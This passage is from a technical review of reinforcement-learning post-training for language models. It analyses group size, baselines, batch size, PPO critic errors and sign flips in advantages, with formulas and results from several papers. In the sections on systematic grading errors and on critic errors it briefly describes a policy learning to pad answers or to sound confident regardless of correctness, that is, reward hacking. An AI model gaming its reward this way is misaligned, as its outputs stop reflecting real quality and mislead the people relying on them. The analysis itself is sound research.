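Larger groups mean fewer prompts, so the c1 part grows with G. The c3 part shrinks, because larger groups estimate the baseline better, and the c2 part does not change at all. To find the minimum, write c1·G as c1 + c1(G − 1). The product of c1(G − 1) and c3/(G − 1) is always c1·c3, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. This requires (G − 1)² = c3/c1, so the best group size is

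G* = 1 + √(c3/c1)

With c1 = 1 and c3 = 49, G* is 8. The last row of the table adds c2 = 49, which is realistic because Gong and colleagues found that c2 and c3 were nearly equal on all five datasets they measured.

| | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the error that depends on G | 51 | 20.3 | 15 | 19.3 | 64.8 |
| Total error with c2 = 49 | 100 | 69.3 | 64 | 68.3 | 113.8 |

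The total is quite flat around the minimum, and halving or doubling the best group size raises it by only 7 or 8%. A group that is too large raises the total less than one that is too small by the same number of responses, because the excess over the minimum is c1(G − G*)²/(G − 1). In this example, a group of 4 adds 5.3 to the minimum and a group of 12 adds 1.5.

Because c2 and c3 are nearly equal, an estimated baseline increases the noise within prompts by a fraction of about 1/(G − 1). The increase is 100% for groups of two, 33% for groups of four, 14% for groups of eight and less than 2% for groups of 64. The wrong signs in a group of eight add little noise because most of them belong to responses close to the average.

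The ratio c3/c1 varied far more between datasets. Gong and colleagues estimated it after 150 training steps, using gradients from the model's last four layers. The excess errors in the table below follow from their estimates and the formula.

| Training data | c3/c1 | G* | Excess error at G = 2 | At G = 4 | At G = 8 | At G = 16 | At G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting numbers between bases | 7 | 3.6 | 20% | 0.3% | 20% | 74% | 420% |
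| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 291 | 18 | 73% | 19% | 4% | 0.1% | 10% |
| DAPO-Math-17k (competition mathematics) | 507 | 24 | 78% | 21% | 6% | 0.6% | 4% |

On the two mathematics datasets, any group size from 8 to 64 comes within 10% of the smallest possible error, so the main thing to avoid there is small groups. On base conversion, a group size of 64 wastes most of the budget, because a batch of 512 responses would cover only eight prompts, and gradients differ a lot between prompts relative to the noise within each prompt.

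Zhou and colleagues had earlier derived a slightly different optimum, √(c3/c1), and called it universal because it does not depend on the budget per step or the length of training. But their constants are the largest values over all possible model parameters, so they stay fixed as the model trains. Gong and colleagues use the constants of the current policy and find that the best group size changes during training.

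*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) seems to contradict universality more directly. It compared groups of 4 to 32 on 7-billion-parameter models and found that small groups were best for small computing budgets and large groups for large ones. But in those runs a larger group also meant more computation per update, whereas the formula holds the number of responses per update fixed. The shift may therefore reflect the benefit of larger batches late in training rather than a change in the best way to divide a batch.

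### Estimating the ratio during training

To adapt the group size, Gong and colleagues interrupt training for a pilot at the start, after step 25 and after every 50th step. In each pilot, the policy answers a sample of prompts, for example 32 prompts with 32 responses each, and the algorithm estimates c1 and c3 from the gradients of these responses. It then keeps the resulting group size until the next pilot. They added the pilot at step 25 because the size chosen at the start tended to be too large for later steps.

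c1 is hard to estimate because it is small compared with the noise in the estimate. Each prompt's gradient is estimated from a finite number of responses, and the resulting sampling noise makes the prompts look more different than they are. On GSM8K, with c1 set to 1, c2 is about 316 and c3 about 291. In a pilot with 32 responses per prompt, the noise adds about 316/32 + 291/(32 × 31), or roughly 10, to the estimate of c1. The formula would then give a best group size of about 6 instead of 18.

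Calculating this bias and subtracting it gives an estimate that is right on average, but in a small pilot the estimate can land near zero or below, and the rule then picks the largest group allowed. Gong and colleagues therefore add a penalty for uncertainty. For each candidate size, they estimate the gradient's error and add 1.28 standard errors, then choose the size with the lowest total. Very large groups get a large penalty because any uncertainty about c1 is multiplied by G. They compared the rules on checkpoints from seven tasks, with 30 combinations of pilot prompts and responses. The rule with the penalty had a lower average error than both the uncorrected and the corrected rule in 27 of the 30 combinations.

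They then trained models with the cautious rule and with fixed group sizes from 2 or 4 up to 64:

| Training | Worst fixed size | Best fixed size | Adaptive size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small tasks, 1.5B model, five runs each | 58.0% (G = 64) | 63.7% (G = 4) | 64.4% |
| DAPO-Math-17k, 8B model, one run | 40.8% (G = 4) | 44.5% (G = 64) | 45.1% |
| AceCode programming problems, 1.3B model, one run | 37.0% (G = 8) | 37.6% (G = 16) | 38.1% |

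The adaptive rule has the best average in each case, by 0.5 to 0.7 points. For the small tasks, the lead is slightly more than twice its standard error. The single runs are weaker evidence because chance differences between runs are apparently larger than the adaptive rule's lead. On DAPO-Math-17k, a fixed group size of 32 scored 41.4%, about three points below both 16 and 64, and no smooth trade-off between prompts and responses would produce such a dip.

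The more convincing benefit is that the rule avoids bad guesses about group size. A developer who had settled on groups of four after the small tasks would have chosen the worst size for the competition problems. The pilots took 7 to 10% of the training time, and the runs with fixed sizes were not given this time for further updates.

The theory leaves out the division by the standard deviation, repeated updates on the same batch, the KL penalty and the Adam optimiser. It also gives every prompt the same number of responses, although extra responses add little for prompts that the policy always or never solves.

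### Borrowing information from other prompts

The rest of the batch can also improve the baseline. If three other responses to a prompt all failed, the leave-one-out baseline is 0, but a true success rate of exactly 0 is unlikely when the policy solves half of the other prompts. In the 1950s and 1960s, Charles Stein and Willard James showed that shrinkage, which means pulling all the estimates towards a common value, gives a smaller total error than leaving each one alone when estimating three or more averages at once from normally distributed data.

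Rewards of 0 and 1 are not normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derived a version that does not need the assumption. The baseline becomes

b = (1 − λ) · (average of the other responses to the prompt) + λ · (average over the other prompts)

Let w be the average variance of rewards within a prompt and a the variance of the true averages across prompts. In a large batch, the error of the baseline is smallest for

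λ = (w/(G − 1)) / (w/(G − 1) + a)

The weight on the other prompts is therefore large when groups are small and when prompts are similarly difficult. The algorithm estimates both variances from the other prompts in the batch, so the baseline never depends on the response it applies to. This satisfies Williams's condition, so the gradient stays unbiased even though the baseline is biased.

Suppose success rates average 0.5 across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then a is 0.09 and w is 0.16. For groups of four, λ is 0.053/(0.053 + 0.09) = 0.37. If three responses fail, the baseline for the fourth is 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.19 instead of 0. The fourth response gets an advantage of +0.81 if it succeeds and −0.19 if it fails, so groups in which every response fails now produce an update.

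This can flip the sign of a response's advantage. On a prompt with a true average reward of 0.1, the baseline averages 0.25. With graded rewards, a response that scores 0.2 on this prompt would usually get a negative advantage even though it is above average, and larger batches would not change that. The average update is still correct.

In large batches the theory predicts that shrinkage cuts the squared error of the baseline by the fraction λ. Zeng and colleagues measured the actual reductions on DAPO problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, taking 128 responses per question to establish the true averages and 256 to establish the true gradient:

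| Responses per prompt | Predicted cut in baseline error, in the example | Measured cut in baseline error | Measured cut in gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 39.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 37% | 25.1% | 8.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 13.4% | 5.7% |

The gradient improves less than the baseline because most of the gradient's noise comes from the sampled responses. If c2 and c3 are equal, the estimated baseline causes 1/G of the noise within prompts. The measured cuts in baseline error should then reduce the gradient error by about 20%, 6% and 2%. The improvement with eight responses is larger than predicted. This may be chance, since the figures average only 20 batches, or shrinkage may move the baseline closer to b*. In the one-parameter example, b* was above the true average for a hard prompt, and shrinkage also raises a hard prompt's baseline by pulling it towards the batch average.

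Zeng and colleagues report that the variance of the gradient during training was 11%, 17%, 32% and 67% lower in four experiments. These figures come from comparing separate runs whose policies had diverged. Even in groups of two, a perfect baseline should not reduce the variance by as much as 67%, so part of that reduction probably comes from differences between the policies.

Shrinkage also improved accuracy on test questions. On GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it beat the best of five other baselines by 0.4 points with two responses per prompt, 0.9 with four and 0.6 with eight, averaged over five runs. The lead was smallest with two responses, but it should have been largest there if lower variance were the whole explanation.

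Zeng and colleagues also used shrinkage with a learned reward model, and the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark rose from 20.2% to 23.4%. Averaging across prompts is less natural with a reward model, because its scores can contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If these constants vary a lot, however, the estimate of a is large and λ falls towards zero, so shrinkage has little effect. Yu and colleagues developed a very similar baseline for a policy that schedules the steps of an image generator, and proved that it improves on leave-one-out if rewards are normally distributed.

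### How many responses a batch can use

So far the number of responses per update has been fixed. Increasing it always reduces the noise, but with diminishing returns, because once an update points almost exactly along the true gradient, more responses cannot improve it much. The critical batch size marks the point where this begins to matter. In a model that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018, the number of updates needed to reach a given performance is

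K = K_min · (1 + B_crit/B)

where B is now the whole batch and K_min the number of updates that perfect gradients would need. At B = B_crit, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and also twice the minimum number of samples. Smaller batches save samples and larger ones save updates.

When each prompt has a group of responses, it is not obvious whether B should count prompts or responses. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (*Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, ICML 2026) split the noise into variation between prompts and variation among responses to the same prompt. The second part dominated in their experiments, so the batch size that matters is approximately the total number of responses. The constants that Gong and colleagues measured imply the same for competition mathematics, where differences between prompts cause little more than 1% of the error at G = 8. For base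 conversion, differences between prompts cause about half the error, so the number of prompts should also matter, separately from the total number of responses.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems from DAPO-Math-17k. They compared 128 prompts in groups of 8 with 64 prompts in groups of 16, then repeated the comparison with twice as many prompts. Runs with the same total number of responses learned at about the same rate. The error formula predicts only a 5% difference between the two group sizes on the full dataset, which is too small to see in a learning curve.

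They also kept groups at eight and varied the number of prompts from 64 to 4,096, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, accuracy depended only on the total number of responses the policy had trained on. At 2,048 prompts, or 16,384 responses per update, accuracy began to deviate from this pattern. Adjusting the learning rate was essential, since when they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without raising it, training needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy.

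Bansal and colleagues found that reusing old responses for further updates substantially raises the critical batch size. They see this as an advantage because it lets more machines work in parallel. In their model, though, the critical batch size rises because responses from an outdated policy give a noisier gradient, which needs a larger batch to average out the noise.

### Errors that larger batches do not remove

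Random grading errors that are independent of the response increase the variance of the reward, which raises c2 and c3 in the error formula but not c1. If half the variance is noise (a reliable share of 0.5), c3 roughly doubles. In the example with c3 = 49, this raises the best group size from 8 to about 11. Noisy grades are therefore a reason to use somewhat larger groups and more responses overall.

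Systematic errors are a different matter. If the grader prefers some kinds of bad response, the proxy reward has a different gradient from the true reward. The estimate is unbiased for the proxy's gradient, so its expected squared distance from the gradient of the true reward is

c1/B + c2/(BG) + c3/(BG(G − 1)) + D²

where D is the distance between the two gradients. Neither B nor G appears in D². With c1 = 1, c2 = c3 = 49 and 512 responses per update, the first three terms add up to 0.125 at the best group size and 0.195 in groups of two. If D² is 0.5, the totals are 0.625 and 0.695. Eight times as many responses would bring the total at the best size down to 0.516, and no batch could bring it below 0.5.

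Zhou, Gong, Zeng and their colleagues all treat the training reward's gradient as the truth, so their measurements cannot detect D. Lowering the variance of the gradient estimate does not correct a wrong reward. If the grader favours long answers regardless of quality, a better group size or a shrinkage baseline may even reduce the number of samples the policy needs to learn to pad its answers.

A critic can cause a similar permanent error even when the reward is accurate. PPO often bootstraps, which means it replaces part of the future reward with the critic's prediction. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), this makes small batches more effective by reducing noise, but an imperfect critic can bias the average update away from the true gradient, and larger batches cannot remove that bias.

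## Errors in the learned baseline of PPO

A critic can supply a baseline even when the policy has written only one response to a prompt, and it can give each token its own baseline. The error in a group mean is random and independent from one group to the next, but a critic that overrates a certain kind of half-finished answer will probably overrate it again at the next training step. Whether this repeated error pushes the policy in a wrong direction depends mainly on a parameter called λ.

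### How the critic learns

The critic is usually a language model whose output layer returns a single number. According to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), developers initialize it from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, or from the reward model if there is one. The critic reads the state, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and learns to predict the remaining reward by minimizing squared error.

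If the reward arrives only at the end, every state in a response has the same target, the final reward. In a correct answer of 2,000 tokens, all 2,000 states get a target of 1, even those just after a mistake that the policy later corrected. This is sound in principle, because the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average outcome of all responses that pass through the state, which is the probability of success when rewards are 0 or 1. In practice, a long state almost never occurs twice, so the critic is trained on only one outcome for it and has to estimate the average from similar states. The correct value also changes whenever the policy does.

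### How λ blends the predictions

PPO turns the predictions into advantages by generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and other colleagues introduced in 2015. Let V_t be the critic's prediction just before token t, and let the response have T tokens and a final reward R. Each token changes the prediction by δ_t = V_{t+1} − V_t, except the last, for which δ_T = R − V_T. The advantage of token t adds up the changes from there on, with less weight on later ones:

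A_t = δ_t + λ·δ_{t+1} + λ²·δ_{t+2} + …

Collecting the terms gives

A_t = λ^(T−t)·R + (1 − λ)·(V_{t+1} + λ·V_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t−1)·V_T) − V_t

The first two terms are a weighted average of the final reward and the later predictions, and V_t is the baseline. At λ = 1 the later predictions have no weight, and the advantage is R − V_t. At λ = 0 it is V_{t+1} − V_t for every token but the last. Developers choose values below 1 because predictions vary less than final rewards, which makes the gradient less noisy. But the weight on the final reward then shrinks quickly with distance from the end of the response. At λ = 0.95, it is only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end.

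The baseline V_t depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens but not on token t, so it meets Williams's condition. An error in it usually adds noise but cannot change the average update, so at λ = 1 the gradient is unbiased however bad the critic is. At lower values of λ, the advantage estimate also uses the critic's later predictions, which do depend on token t. If the critic overrates the states that one token leads to, that token gets too much credit every time the policy samples it, which biases what the policy learns.

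If a wrong answer has three tokens, predictions of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.5, and a final reward of 0, the changes from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the reward, are +0.4, −0.4 and −0.5.

| λ | Advantage of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0.95 | −0.43 | −0.88 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.075 | −0.65 | −0.50 |
| 0 | +0.40 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

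At λ = 0.5, the first token of a failed response becomes more likely. This is correct if the prediction of 0.9 was right, because the first token then raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 and the second undid that gain. GAE is meant to credit the two tokens separately. But if the true value of the state after the first token was 0.5, the first token's advantage should have been −0.125, and PPO reinforces the token only because the critic overrated that state.

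Even with a perfect critic, a single token's advantage can have the wrong sign. Suppose a token lowers the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.4. At λ = 1, its advantage is +0.2 in the 40% of cases where the response still succeeds and −0.8 in the other 60%. These average to −0.4, the token's true effect, so the errors cancel over many samples, as they do with small groups. The errors that λ < 1 introduces do not cancel this way.

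In the *LightningRL* (2026) experiments with a model that generates text in blocks, adding a critic lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 90.3% to 80.7%. *LightningRL* suggests that critic errors flipped advantage signs, but it did not measure the signs.

### Predictions that are too low or too high

The simplest error is a constant offset. Suppose rewards on a prompt are normally distributed and λ is 1. Then 84% of responses get a positive advantage if the critic's prediction is one standard deviation too low, and 16% do if it is one standard deviation too high.

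With rewards of 0 and 1, a prediction between the two values can't reverse the sign of an advantage at λ = 1, but it changes the relative sizes of the advantages for successes and failures. On a prompt the policy solves half the time, a critic that predicts 0.2 gives successes an advantage of +0.8 and failures −0.2. A prediction of 0.8 gives them +0.2 and −0.8.

When λ is below 1 and the critic overrates every unfinished state by a constant c, most of the error cancels between V_t and the later predictions, leaving an error of −c·λ^(T−t) in the advantage. The token that ends the response gets the full −c, while tokens long before the end get almost none of it. On average, the policy therefore learns to keep writing. If the critic underrates every unfinished state, the policy learns to stop early.

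*Start Classifying* (2026) measured the average advantage of correct and wrong responses during a PPO run on mathematics with rewards of 0 and 1 and λ = 1. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the averages were +0.78 for correct responses and −0.10 for wrong ones at step 30, and +0.23 and −0.60 by step 300. A correct baseline would produce some of this shift, because its advantages must average zero and successes become more common as the policy improves. But the step-300 advantages would average zero only if 72% of responses were correct, and the policy's accuracy on the whole test was 34%. The measurement left out problems that the policy always or never solved, which raises the success rate, but probably not to 72%.

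The paper also checked the critic directly, by estimating true values from 256 continuations of each state. Consistent with the earlier evidence, the critic overrated states that would probably fail and underrated those that would probably succeed. Replacing the critic's single output with a probability distribution over 101 possible values, and using its mean as the prediction, brought the two averages to +0.46 and −0.47. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% to 18.7%.

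*Start Classifying* describes the imbalance as one that normalising advantages over the batch would not remove. This seems wrong, because normalising subtracts the batch mean. With equal numbers of right and wrong responses, that subtraction alone would make +0.23 and −0.60 equal and opposite. Normalising would still leave errors that differ between prompts or between states of the same response, and those may matter more.

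### Committal behaviour

An offset leaves the average update unchanged at λ = 1, but it can still affect where training ends up, because each update changes what the policy samples next. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this in bandit problems, where a policy repeatedly picks one of a few actions, called arms, and receives that arm's reward. With a low baseline, almost any arm the policy picks becomes more likely to be picked again, which they call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes the chosen arm less likely, so the policy keeps trying others.

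Their simplest case has two arms with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, so both advantages are positive. After 200 steps, 5%, 14% or 22% of the runs had settled on the arm with reward 0, depending on the step size. These runs used the natural policy gradient, which in such problems divides each update by the sampled arm's probability, so sampling a rare arm causes a large update.

They then constructed a bandit in which even the variance-minimising baseline is committal. Its three arms have rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Suppose the policy pulls them 30%, 65% and 5% of the time. Rare arms have the largest gradients here, so the variance-minimising baseline is about 0.18, close to the rarest arm's reward of 0. The second arm then has an advantage of +0.52 and gains probability whenever the policy pulls it. If the baseline were the policy's true average reward of 0.755, the second arm's advantage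 would be −0.055.

Chung and colleagues prove that the variance-minimising baseline can make the policy settle permanently on a suboptimal arm. With a baseline between 0.7 and 1, the variance is higher but the policy reaches the best arm with certainty, because only that arm can have a positive advantage. They also compared baselines half a point above and half a point below the variance-minimising one. Both have the same variance, but only the lower one left some runs stuck.

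*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that with the true average reward as the baseline and a suitable learning rate, the natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with certainty, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. The paper attributes this to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance, since the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. Without a baseline, a run of pulls on a poor arm shrinks the chance of trying anything else exponentially, so the policy may never try another arm. With the true average as the baseline, when one arm dominates the policy, the average approaches that arm's reward and its advantage approaches zero. The probabilities of the other arms then fall no faster than 1/t, which is slow enough for the policy to keep returning to them.

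This argument depends on the signs being correct. If each arm's reward is fixed, every update with the exact baseline raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged. The update moves probability towards the sampled arm if its reward is above the average and away from it if its reward is below, while the probabilities of the other arms stay in the same proportion to one another.

PPO's critic does not provide the exact average, and these results do not carry over directly to language models. They concern policies with a separate parameter for every action, updated one sample at a time, whereas a batch of several hundred responses averages out many of the individual pushes. Chung and colleagues prove that with the ordinary gradient in the two-armed problem, the policy eventually finds the better arm, although with a negative baseline it can stay near the worse one for a long time. They saw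 a similar pattern in a small maze with three goals, where the agent with the lowest baseline reached none of them. An offset in the critic could plausibly reduce the variety of a language model's answers in this way, but that remains to be tested.

### Measuring critics against repeated continuations

Critics are easy to check in language models. A researcher can have the policy write many continuations of an unfinished response and count how many succeed. With enough continuations, the success rate estimates the state's value as accurately as desired. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per state for DeepSeekMath 7B, trained on the MATH problems. They also sampled five next steps from the same state and checked whether the critic rated the best one highest.

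In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the critic at least predicts the direction in which the chance of success changes. Using Qwen3-8B-Base, they compared its predictions at nine points along each response with estimates from 128 continuations. In one response, the policy correctly derived that sin²x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

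Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Privy to the Foil*, tested how often the critic ranked an unfinished response that later succeeded above one that later failed, and whether it could identify the most promising of several responses to the same prompt.

| Test | Score from guessing | PPO's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction within 0.05 of the true value | – | Low at first, rising to 65% |
| Best of five next steps | 20% | Near 20% for most of training |
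| Direction of change between two points | 50% | 50.3%, falling to 45.9% |
| Later success rated above later failure, near the end | 50% | 78% |
| Best of several responses to one prompt, near the end (scaled so that guessing scores 0) | 0% | About 15% |

The critic has evidently learned something about which responses succeed, but very little about which steps help. Kazemnejad et al. and Liang et al. both found that its error grows towards the end of a response, where the states are most varied. Kazemnejad et al. ruled out undertraining as the cause because their critics explained 70 to 90% of the variance in rewards, but a critic can explain much of that variance by recognising which prompts are hard.

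Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Hista and Numca*, where they trained critics for a fixed 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 40 responses per problem. On problems the critic had not seen, its average error was 0.161 at λ = 1 and 0.169 at λ = 0.95. Using the average reward of the 40 responses for every state gave 0.164, and the critic's predictions mostly stayed close to that average. The reference values came from only 20 continuations, so part of each error is noise in the reference, which makes the methods look more alike than they are. A critic that predicts roughly the prompt's average at every state would rate likely failures too high and likely successes too low, which is also the pattern in *Start Classifying*.

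### Better values and better policies

Kazemnejad and colleagues propose VinePPO, which has no critic. At each reasoning step, the policy samples nine extra continuations, and their average reward serves as the value. The advantage of a step is the value after it minus the value before it, as at λ = 0. The errors in these values average zero and are redrawn every time, so the gradient stays unbiased, whereas a critic's errors could bias it. An iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy sooner overall, 1.5 times as fast with the larger model and 3 times as fast with the smaller one.

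Other methods keep the critic and improve it. TPPO's critic predicts a change at each token and adds the changes up, in log-odds, to obtain the value. Liang and colleagues show the critic other responses to the same prompt, marked as right or wrong. The response under evaluation is not among them, so the baseline remains valid. Both groups trained with eight responses per prompt and λ = 1, and both also ran VAPO, an extension of PPO for long reasoning:

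| Policy | PPO | GRPO | VAPO | PPO with the improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base (*TPPO*) | 34.6% | 35.4% | 32.0% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (*TPPO*) | 37.5% | 38.5% | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (*Privy to the Foil*) | 43.5% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B (*Privy to the Foil*) | 47.9% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 51.6% |

Standard PPO does slightly worse than GRPO in every row, as expected if its critic predicts little more than an average for each prompt. Better critics produce large gains, probably by reducing noise in the gradient, since at λ = 1 the gradient has no bias to remove.

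It is also unclear how much of TPPO's gain comes from following the course of a response more closely. When Wang and colleagues trained different critics on the same fixed policy, theirs got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.5% for a standard critic. They report a much larger improvement, 15 to 20 percentage points, in how often the sign of the advantage agrees with a reference based on continuations. But with rewards of 0 and 1 and λ = 1, the two signs can differ only if the critic predicts 0 or less, or 1 or more, or if the reference advantage is exactly zero. Only the standard critic can make such predictions, so the measure is weak evidence of how well either critic assigns credit to individual steps.

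### Value pretraining

VAPO builds on Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), an earlier attempt to repair the critic. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) introduced VC-PPO for responses with long chains of reasoning, and the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025) describes its two changes. The first is to pretrain the critic on the final rewards of responses from a frozen policy, before the policy starts to learn. Critics are otherwise copied from a reward model, which learns to score finished responses and isn't trained to score unfinished ones.

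The second change, decoupled GAE, uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. In standard PPO, the critic's target is V_t + A_t. At λ = 1 this target is the final reward, but at lower λ it includes the critic's predictions for later states, so errors at one state spread to the states before it. Decoupling allows the critic to use λ = 1 and learn from the final reward, while the policy keeps a lower λ to reduce noise.

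*VAPO* (2025) adopts both changes and adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response. Length matters because the final reward carries less weight at tokens further from the end. At 1,000 tokens back, it keeps 37% of its weight if λ is 0.999 and effectively none if λ is 0.95.

In the comparisons above, VAPO clearly beat PPO in one case out of four and clearly lost in another. VAPO also changes several things besides the critic, such as adding a training loss on correct responses, so these results don't isolate the critic's effect. Stronger evidence comes from Liang and colleagues, who pretrained their PPO critic for 50 steps, and *Start Classifying*, which pretrained its own for 30. Both still measured the large errors described here. Pretraining gives the critic a better start, but it does not keep the predictions accurate once the policy begins to change.

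### Errors that repeat and errors that are redrawn

In a group of eight responses to a prompt that the policy solves half the time, the leave-one-out baseline is typically off by 0.19. Averaged over 100 such groups, the error shrinks to about 0.02. A critic that overrates the same prompts by 0.1 has a smaller error at any single step, but its average error after 100 steps may still be 0.1. The error also extends to similar prompts, because one network estimates values for all of them. Sampling more responses per prompt does not average this error away, and more data helps only to the extent that the critic learns from it.

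At λ = 1 this persistence does limited harm, since the average update is still right at every step and the errors only add noise and committal behaviour. Below λ = 1, a repeated error acts like a flaw in the reward. For example, if the critic overrates states in which the response sounds confident, tokens that lead to those states gain probability step after step, whether or not the answers are correct. This would resemble reward hacking, but the critic's continued training works against it. As the policy moves into the overrated states and fails there, the critic trains on those failures and its predictions fall, whereas a frozen reward model would keep giving the same high scores.

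## Training runs with accurate rewards and different group sizes

The formulas for wrong signs apply to a fixed policy, so training runs are needed to measure how much these errors harm a policy that keeps changing. Math problems suit these runs because a rule-based checker makes few grading mistakes, so any harm from small groups should come from sampling. In most experiments, groups of two produce weaker models than groups of eight or sixteen, but researchers disagree about whether the cause is wrong signs or less training.

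### Measuring and injecting sign flips

*MC-GRPO* measured sign flips in three combinations of model and dataset. In each, the policy generated 128 responses to each of 250 prompts, and the 128 rewards for a prompt gave a nearly exact baseline. For each prompt, the experiment then drew 20 random subsets of each size (two, four and eight responses) and counted how often a subset's baseline gave a response a different sign than the 128-response baseline did. Flips were more common in smaller subsets, and a median baseline produced fewer of them than a mean.

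What these rates mean depends on the rewards. On GSM8K, an exact match with the reference answer earns 2 and a wrong answer earns 0. The appendix gives a reward of 1.5 for the right number in a different form, but the main text lists the rewards as 0, 1 and 2. On the harder MATH problems, a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one earns 0, and putting the answer in a box earns another point.

An answer with a middle reward can get an advantage with the wrong sign. Suppose half of a policy's answers to a GSM8K prompt score 2, a fifth score 1.5 and the rest score 0, for an average of 1.3. A correct answer that scores only 1.5 because of its format is still above average. But in a group of two, the other answer scores 2 half the time, which gives the 1.5 answer a negative advantage, and the update then penalises it.

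If the answers to a prompt earn only two different rewards, however, a group can reduce an advantage to zero but cannot reverse its sign. *MC-GRPO* does not specify whether it counted zeros as flips, which could greatly change the result. If a policy succeeds on 80% of attempts, all rewards are equal, and so all advantages are zero, in 68% of pairs and 17% of groups of eight. Those would be the flip rates if zeros counted as flips, and both rates would be 0% if they did not.

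It is also puzzling that the mean and median baselines had different flip rates in subsets of two, since the median of two numbers is normally their mean. The rates can differ only if the median baseline used an extra response or took one of the two rewards as the median.

*MC-GRPO* tested whether sign flips cause harm by training Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K with groups of eight and reversing the signs of a random fraction of the advantages. Accuracy fell steadily as the fraction rose, and flipping 5% lowered it by about four points.

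These random flips hit large advantages as often as small ones, whereas the sign errors that small groups cause mostly affect responses close to the average and cancel over many groups. Random flips do not cancel, so flipping 5% of the signs shortens the average update by 10%. When rewards have two values, a random flip can even lower the probability of a correct answer, which small groups never do. The experiment shows that reversed signs are harmful but does not measure the harm from small groups.

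### The median baseline

The method that *MC-GRPO* proposes samples one extra response per prompt, so that an odd number of rewards has a unique median. It subtracts this median, divides by the median absolute deviation and leaves the median response out of the update, since its advantage is zero. Each update therefore still uses G responses per prompt. Qwen3-1.7B reached the following accuracies on GSM8K:

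| Training | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 78.9% | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| GRPO with an extra response, dropping the one with the smallest advantage | 79.7% | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| GRPO with the median | 83.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 79.2% | 83.2% | 84.7% |
| Dr. GRPO with the median | 85.4% | 86.4% | 87.3% |

With a median baseline, groups of two score within about a point of ordinary groups of eight. Adding a response while keeping the mean made little difference, so the extra response alone does not explain this. The results need some caution because the test has 1,319 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about one point. Two tables also give different group sizes for the 83.5% run, 3 + 1 and 2 + 1. Another table, for a reward that combines accuracy and format, cannot count as evidence because its caption describes the numbers as placeholders.

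The method's definition also has a gap when an odd-sized group contains only two different rewards. More than half of the responses then share the median reward, so the median absolute deviation is zero, and only a small constant keeps the algorithm from dividing by zero. If that constant were 10⁻⁴, a lone correct answer with a reward of 2 would get an advantage of 20,000.

AdamW removes most of the effect of such a large scale, but the KL penalty would become negligible next to the advantages, which could improve accuracy by itself. *MC-GRPO* used a KL coefficient of 0.04, which gave clearly worse results than 0.01 or 0.0075 on a different task in Lian's (2025) *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*. But the weaker KL penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because the median also helped Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by any measure of spread.

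With two-valued rewards, the median cannot help by correcting signs, because none are wrong. But it does change the update. In a group of three with one success, the success gets a positive advantage and both failures get zero. With two successes, only the failure gets a nonzero advantage. If p is the policy's success rate on the prompt, the average update without division is proportional to

(p² + (1 − p)²) · ∇p

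This still points towards a higher success rate, but a prompt with p = 0.1 gets 1.64 times as much weight as one with p = 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation has nearly the same effect in large groups. A group of three is also 1.5 times as likely as a pair to contain both successes and failures.

The gains at larger group sizes also suggest that the median does not help mainly by correcting sampling errors. If it did, the gain should have kept shrinking as larger groups made the baseline more accurate. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the MATH problems, the median added 3.1 points at G = 2, 2.6 at G = 4 and 2.6 at G = 8. The gain did keep shrinking for some other models, such as Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, so sign errors on intermediate rewards may still explain part of the benefit there.

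### Two responses against sixteen

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared groups of two and sixteen in *It Takes Two*. They reported that groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, with 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time.

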